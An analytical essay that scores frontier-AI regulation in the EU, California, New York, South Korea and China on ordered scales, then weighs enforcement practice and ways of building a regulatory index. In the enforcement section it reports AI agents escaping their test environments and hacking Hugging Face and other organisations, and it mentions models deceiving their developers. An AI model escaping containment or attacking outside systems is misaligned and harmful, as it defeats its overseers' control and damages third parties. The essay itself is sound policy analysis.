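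The next step is to write an ordered scale for each item. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classifies binding AI rules by 11 metrics and includes only elements that coders can assess without excessive discretion. This restriction makes the coding more reliable, and it suits questions such as whether a law is in force or how large its fines are. But it would exclude the question of whether a required risk assessment must meet a quality standard, which is an important part of stringency. The scales below therefore allow some discretion, with written criteria meant to limit it.

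| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No rules on severe risks apply | They apply if officials find that further conditions hold | They apply automatically | They can also reach equally capable models that used less computation |
| Risk assessment | None | By the developer's own method | The law requires the developer to assess and reduce severe risks | A regulator can also reject the assessment |
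| Outside testing | None | The developer must disclose whether outsiders tested the model | A regulator can test the model | Every such model needs an outside test |
| Security | None | The developer must follow its own plan | The law requires adequate protection | A regulator also sets detailed standards |
| Incident reporting | None | No fixed deadline | Within 15 days | Within 3 days |
| Approval before release | None | The developer must publish or file information | A regulator can delay release | The developer needs permission |
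| Power to halt | None | A regulator can order the developer to correct a breach | A regulator can take the model off the market | A regulator can also stop training |
| Maximum penalty | None | Under 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% to 1% | Over 1% |
| Internal use | No duties before release | The developer must follow and report on its own plan | The law requires the developer to reduce the risks | A regulator can also test the model at this stage |

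### Five regimes in December 2026

The next table applies these scales to five sets of rules, counting only rules written for AI. A range marks an item on which two careful coders could differ. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its column shows what it will require. A coder who scored only laws in force in December 2026 would give it zero on every item.

| Item | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act | China, generative AI rules |
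|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 0–3 |
| Risk assessment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Outside testing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | 1–2 | 2 | 3 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Approval before release | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0–3 |
| Power to halt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1–2 | 2 |
| Maximum penalty | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal use | 0–2 | 1 | 1 | 0–2 | 0 |
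| **Total out of 27** | **17–20** | **10** | **11–12** | **5–11** | **3–16** |

The EU's marks come mainly from Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The developer must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or, once one exists, a European standard. Otherwise it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which is why risk assessment gets full marks. The code sets fixed deadlines for incident reports, but signing it is voluntary, so one coder might give incident reporting a 1 and another a 2.

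In the European Commission's official text of the AI Act, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets it fine a developer that ignores such a request or refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be $300 million for the reference developer. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposed delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

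California's law, in force since January 2026, relies much more on the developer's own rules. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the full text. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and secures its unreleased models. The state can sue a developer that violates its own framework, but a developer can limit that risk by committing to little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a ten-thousandth of the reference developer's revenue.

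Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. One analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version that would have required audits from 2030, which the enacted law does not require. Another records that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that ban. It mostly follows California's law, but requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

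California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. A court might read New York's wording as the heavier duty, but both laws score 1 on this scale.

New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. A mark of 1 is probably fairer than the 2 for approval before release, even though the requirement resembles a licence. The statement covers only details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk.

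South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. On paper, that is a heavier duty than California's. But the government's decree adds further conditions to the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, and when the Act took effect the government believed no model yet met them all. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. California's maximum is about 50 times larger, but both get 1 because the scale is too coarse to separate them.

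### Thirteen points for one word

China's range is the widest in the table. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials test the models before release and can suspend a service that breaks the rules. In form, this is the strictest of the five regimes, because only China requires developers to get something close to permission. Cullen International, a regulatory research firm that compared 14 jurisdictions in July 2026, calls China the most extensive example of binding AI obligations outside a comprehensive AI law.

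China's mandatory safety assessments mostly cover illegal content, discrimination and similar harms. A coder who counts any mandatory safety assessment would give China 16 points, while one who counts only assessments of severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, would give it 3. Both coders have read the rules correctly but disagree about what "safety" means, and training in coding would not settle that. The club would have to decide on a meaning in advance, knowing roughly how the decision would affect China.

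The rule that only AI law counts also affects scores. China and South Korea have general cybersecurity laws whose duties to protect networks and report attacks could cover the theft of a model. Counting those laws would raise both countries' scores, but coders would then have to search every other country's general law too.

The United States poses a different problem, because a club of countries would have to give it a single score. The federal government has no counterpart to the California and New York laws. Cullen International reports that the US has no comprehensive federal AI regulation and actively discourages state rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump aimed at limiting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override state law, and California's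 SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The US would therefore score about 10 if the club counted state law and zero if it did not. If Congress pre-empted the state laws, only federal law would count.

Most other countries would score close to zero. Four of the 14 jurisdictions Cullen International covers rely on voluntary schemes alone, including Singapore, which does well in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but chose a national plan instead in December 2025, according to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries* (2026). It is correct for a stringency measure to give a country zero for having no binding rules, but the measure then can't rank the many countries that have none.

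Under equal weights, the EU comes first in the table on any reading, because its lowest possible total of 17 is higher than China's highest of 16. But if approval before release counted three times, China's highest total would be 22, level with the EU's highest. The order of California and South Korea is open even under equal weights.

### What the regulators have done

None of these marks reflects enforcement. The EU offers the best evidence on enforcement so far, because the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement, and secure channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

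Staff are easy to count. The two units of the Commission's AI Office that deal with compliance and with the most advanced models employ 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 2026). About 40 people work in the AI safety unit, according to a New York Times investigation cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Lawfare cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Forty specialists may be enough to question a dozen developers, but testing all of their models as well would be much harder.

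The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Earlier that summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three other organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

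On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's reply that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. After four months of enforcement, the EU has staff and has demanded documents, but it has not announced a fine or ordered anyone to withdraw a model. That is not slow for a European regulator, but a cautious assessor would still call the regime unproven.

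Counting fines is a poor way to grade practice, since a regulator that fines nobody may have compliant companies or may not be checking for violations. A better method is to compare how each regime handled the same incident, such as one of the summer's breaches. Those breaches also show a flaw in the scales above, which give New York full marks for incident reporting because of its 72-hour deadline, even though New York and California share a narrow definition of a critical incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Unless that exception applied, a developer would not have to report a hack that injured nobody. The EU gets only 1 or 2 because the Act sets no deadline, yet Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under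 the Act.

In the one real case, the lower-scoring regime was probably the one that required a report. The scale gave higher marks to short deadlines because deadlines are easy to measure. A better item would score which events a developer must report, but coders would disagree about that more often.

Practice is also harder to observe outside the EU. California will publish only anonymised, combined figures on incidents, starting in January 2027, and New York will do the same a year later. An assessor would need access to confidential files to learn whether officials had followed up on any report.

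### The dispute over research

The EU's range on internal use comes from a legal dispute that the investigations may settle. The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption puts the summer's tests beyond the Commission's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

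Three points support a broader reading of the Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which would be odd if the Act never covered development. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption covers only the time before release, so it may not apply to tests on a model the company was already selling.

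It seems harder to argue that the escape was testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. The escaped agents did reach real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an accidental escape hardly fits.

A developer that uses its model only for internal processes has not normally placed it on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk, so the law would cover the reference developer's three months of internal use. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, still finds some uncertainty about internal deployment of general-purpose models.

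A coder would give the EU 0 for internal use on the narrow reading of the Act and 2 on the broad reading. When the Commission or a court settles the matter, the score will change without any amendment to the Act. On the narrow reading, California and New York are stricter than the EU on this point, because both require developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

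### Two ways to pair law with practice

Two existing schemes grade law and practice separately. One is Business Ready, or B-READY, the World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*. Its first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies on ten topics, such as starting a business and resolving disputes. For each topic, it gives separate scores for the quality of regulations, the public services that help firms comply, and how efficiently things work in practice. The data come from experts and from surveys of firms. The Bank does not combine the scores into an overall ranking, like the one governments had fought over in *Doing Business*.

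The surveys address the old complaint that *Doing Business* measured rules that firms never experienced, but they would be hard to copy for frontier AI. The Bank can survey hundreds of firms in a country and keep each one anonymous. A country with two frontier developers would yield only two answers, and the regulator could easily guess who gave them. Each company would also have reason to call the rules burdensome if it wanted lighter ones, or effective if it wanted its country to stay in the club.

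The Financial Action Task Force offers a better model. It has 40 recommendations on matters such as customer checks and the seizure of criminal assets. Assessors rate a country's laws and institutions against each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities actually investigate and prosecute money laundering. To judge effectiveness, they visit the country, interview officials and banks, and look at cases and statistics.

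The two sets of grades often differ. In 2022 the Task Force reported that 76% of the countries assessed had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, but that many still struggled to make their systems work. An index of legal texts would have reflected mainly the high rate of implementation.

The Task Force doesn't add the grades up either. In its fourth round of assessments, a country faced closer review if, for example, it received one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more recommendations, or a low grade for effectiveness on six or more outcomes. Strong laws could not make up for poor effectiveness, because failing either test was enough to trigger the review. The review led to a negotiated plan, and usually only countries that made too little progress went on the public lists.

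For AI, the same method would give the EU a high grade for its law and a provisional one for practice. South Korea would get a middling grade for its law, and no grade for practice until its government starts imposing fines or examines a qualifying model. But these assessments take teams of experts many months, and the member governments approve the results. An AI club that adopted this method would get better evidence but lose the speed and apparent neutrality that made an index attractive.

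### Where the design breaks down

Frontier AI has no counterpart to the prices and measured emissions behind the OECD's environmental work. The obvious substitute is accidents, but they would have to be common before they could tell a strict regime from a lax one. Suppose strict rules halve the rate of severe accidents, and equal numbers of developers work under strict and lax rules for the same length of time. About a third of accidents would then happen under strict rules, instead of half. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need

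$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}}}{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}}\right)^2 \approx 68$$

severe accidents. Nobody would want to wait for that much evidence. Near misses like the summer's breaches are more common, but counting them would penalise good reporting, as the incident counts in the *Global Index for AI Safety* do.

Many applicants have no frontier developer, so the reference case can test their law but can't show whether their regulator would cope with a real company. A club could instead hold an exercise that gives the regulator access to a test model with a known dangerous capability and a month to find it. This would test technical skill fairly well, but not whether officials would stand up to a company that employed thousands of people and had influence with the president.

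The computation threshold would also cover less as training became more efficient. If efficiency only doubled each year, developers could match the reference model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations after one year and 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> after two. The two-year model would be just as dangerous but would fall outside the California and New York laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The European Commission can designate a capable model that used less computation, which is why the EU gets the top mark for coverage. The club could instead define its reference case by capability, such as a model that passes a given test of biological knowledge. Coders would then have to keep estimating how much computation such a model needs, because most of these laws still use computation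 thresholds.

The hardest part is working out what a law adds to what developers would do anyway. The California and New York legislatures both wrote into their laws that the major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily. Suppose that, without any law, the reference developer would still assess risks, disclose outside testing, follow a security plan and publish a report at release. Four of California's 10 points are then for things the developer would do anyway, which leaves 6. The same subtraction leaves the EU with 13 to 16.

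Nobody knows how much to subtract from a country's score for precautions its companies would take without the law. Companies may behave well partly because they expect legislation otherwise, in which case some of their caution is due to the law. Subtraction would also perversely raise a country's score if its developers abandoned their voluntary policies, because the unchanged law would then require more than they did by choice. A club would do better to score the legal duties in full and publish an estimate of current practice beside them. That score would measure what the law guarantees, which is slightly different from stringency but more useful for deciding whether to trust a country next year.

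### A total, a checklist or a profile

If the club set a pass mark of 10 out of 27, the EU, California and New York would pass, and the results for South Korea and China would depend on the coder. The case for using a total is that countries can protect people in different ways. A regime with large fines and fast reporting might work as well as one with licences. A total gives credit for either approach, and for partial progress.

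But adding the points assumes that a point on one item is worth the same as a point on any other, which nobody has justified. California scores 10 although no official can take a dangerous model off the market, because it makes up the points with items such as publishing a report at release and filing summaries. The ten-indicator example showed how governments could exploit this, and California's score has the same problem although nobody was trying to exploit the scoring.

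A checklist of minimum requirements avoids such trades, because a national strategy could not compensate for a missing power. It would also show a country that failed what it had to change. The club might set three requirements: the law obliges developers to reduce severe risks, an authority can test a model, and an authority can take a model off the market. Each corresponds to a mark of at least 2. The EU would pass, California and New York would fail all three, and South Korea would fail on testing. Whether China passed would depend on how "safety" is defined.

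Checklists have their own drawbacks. Like MCC's hard hurdles, each compulsory item can exclude a country because of one error in a borderline case. A list also tends to preserve the regulatory fashions of the year it was written, and governments may do only what it requires. If it is too strict, no country will qualify. The sample standard of Trager and colleagues requires licences for developing and deploying large models, and none of these five regimes would meet it in full. China's registration comes closest, but it covers services offered to the public, not training.

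Some of these problems shrink if the requirements describe functions rather than legal instruments. For example, a licensing agency, a court that acts quickly or a regulator with emergency powers could each meet the requirement that someone independent of the developer can stop a release. Assessing whether a court acts quickly takes judgement, however, so a reviewer would have to replace the coder who records only yes or no.

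A published profile would give the nine grades for the law beside grades for practice, with the legal text behind each and a note wherever the coders disagreed. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* resolved discrepancies in its coding through regular team meetings. That makes sense for a single dataset, but a club should also publish each coder's marks from before the meeting, because a country close to a requirement would want to know that the experts had been split. Users could also read the same profile differently. A government deciding whether to export chips might care most about security, while one that buys AI services might look first at incident reporting.

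A profile alone doesn't settle whether a country qualifies for admission, so ministers could admit an ally with poor grades by stressing its two good ones. A checklist leaves them less discretion, so the two work best together. Countries would have to perform a few compulsory functions to be admitted, and reviewers would use the profile to judge whether they do. Unlike a total score of 18, the profile for the EU in December 2026 would show strong legal powers, four months of enforcement, no orders or fines, and an unresolved dispute about whether the law applies to a model before its release.
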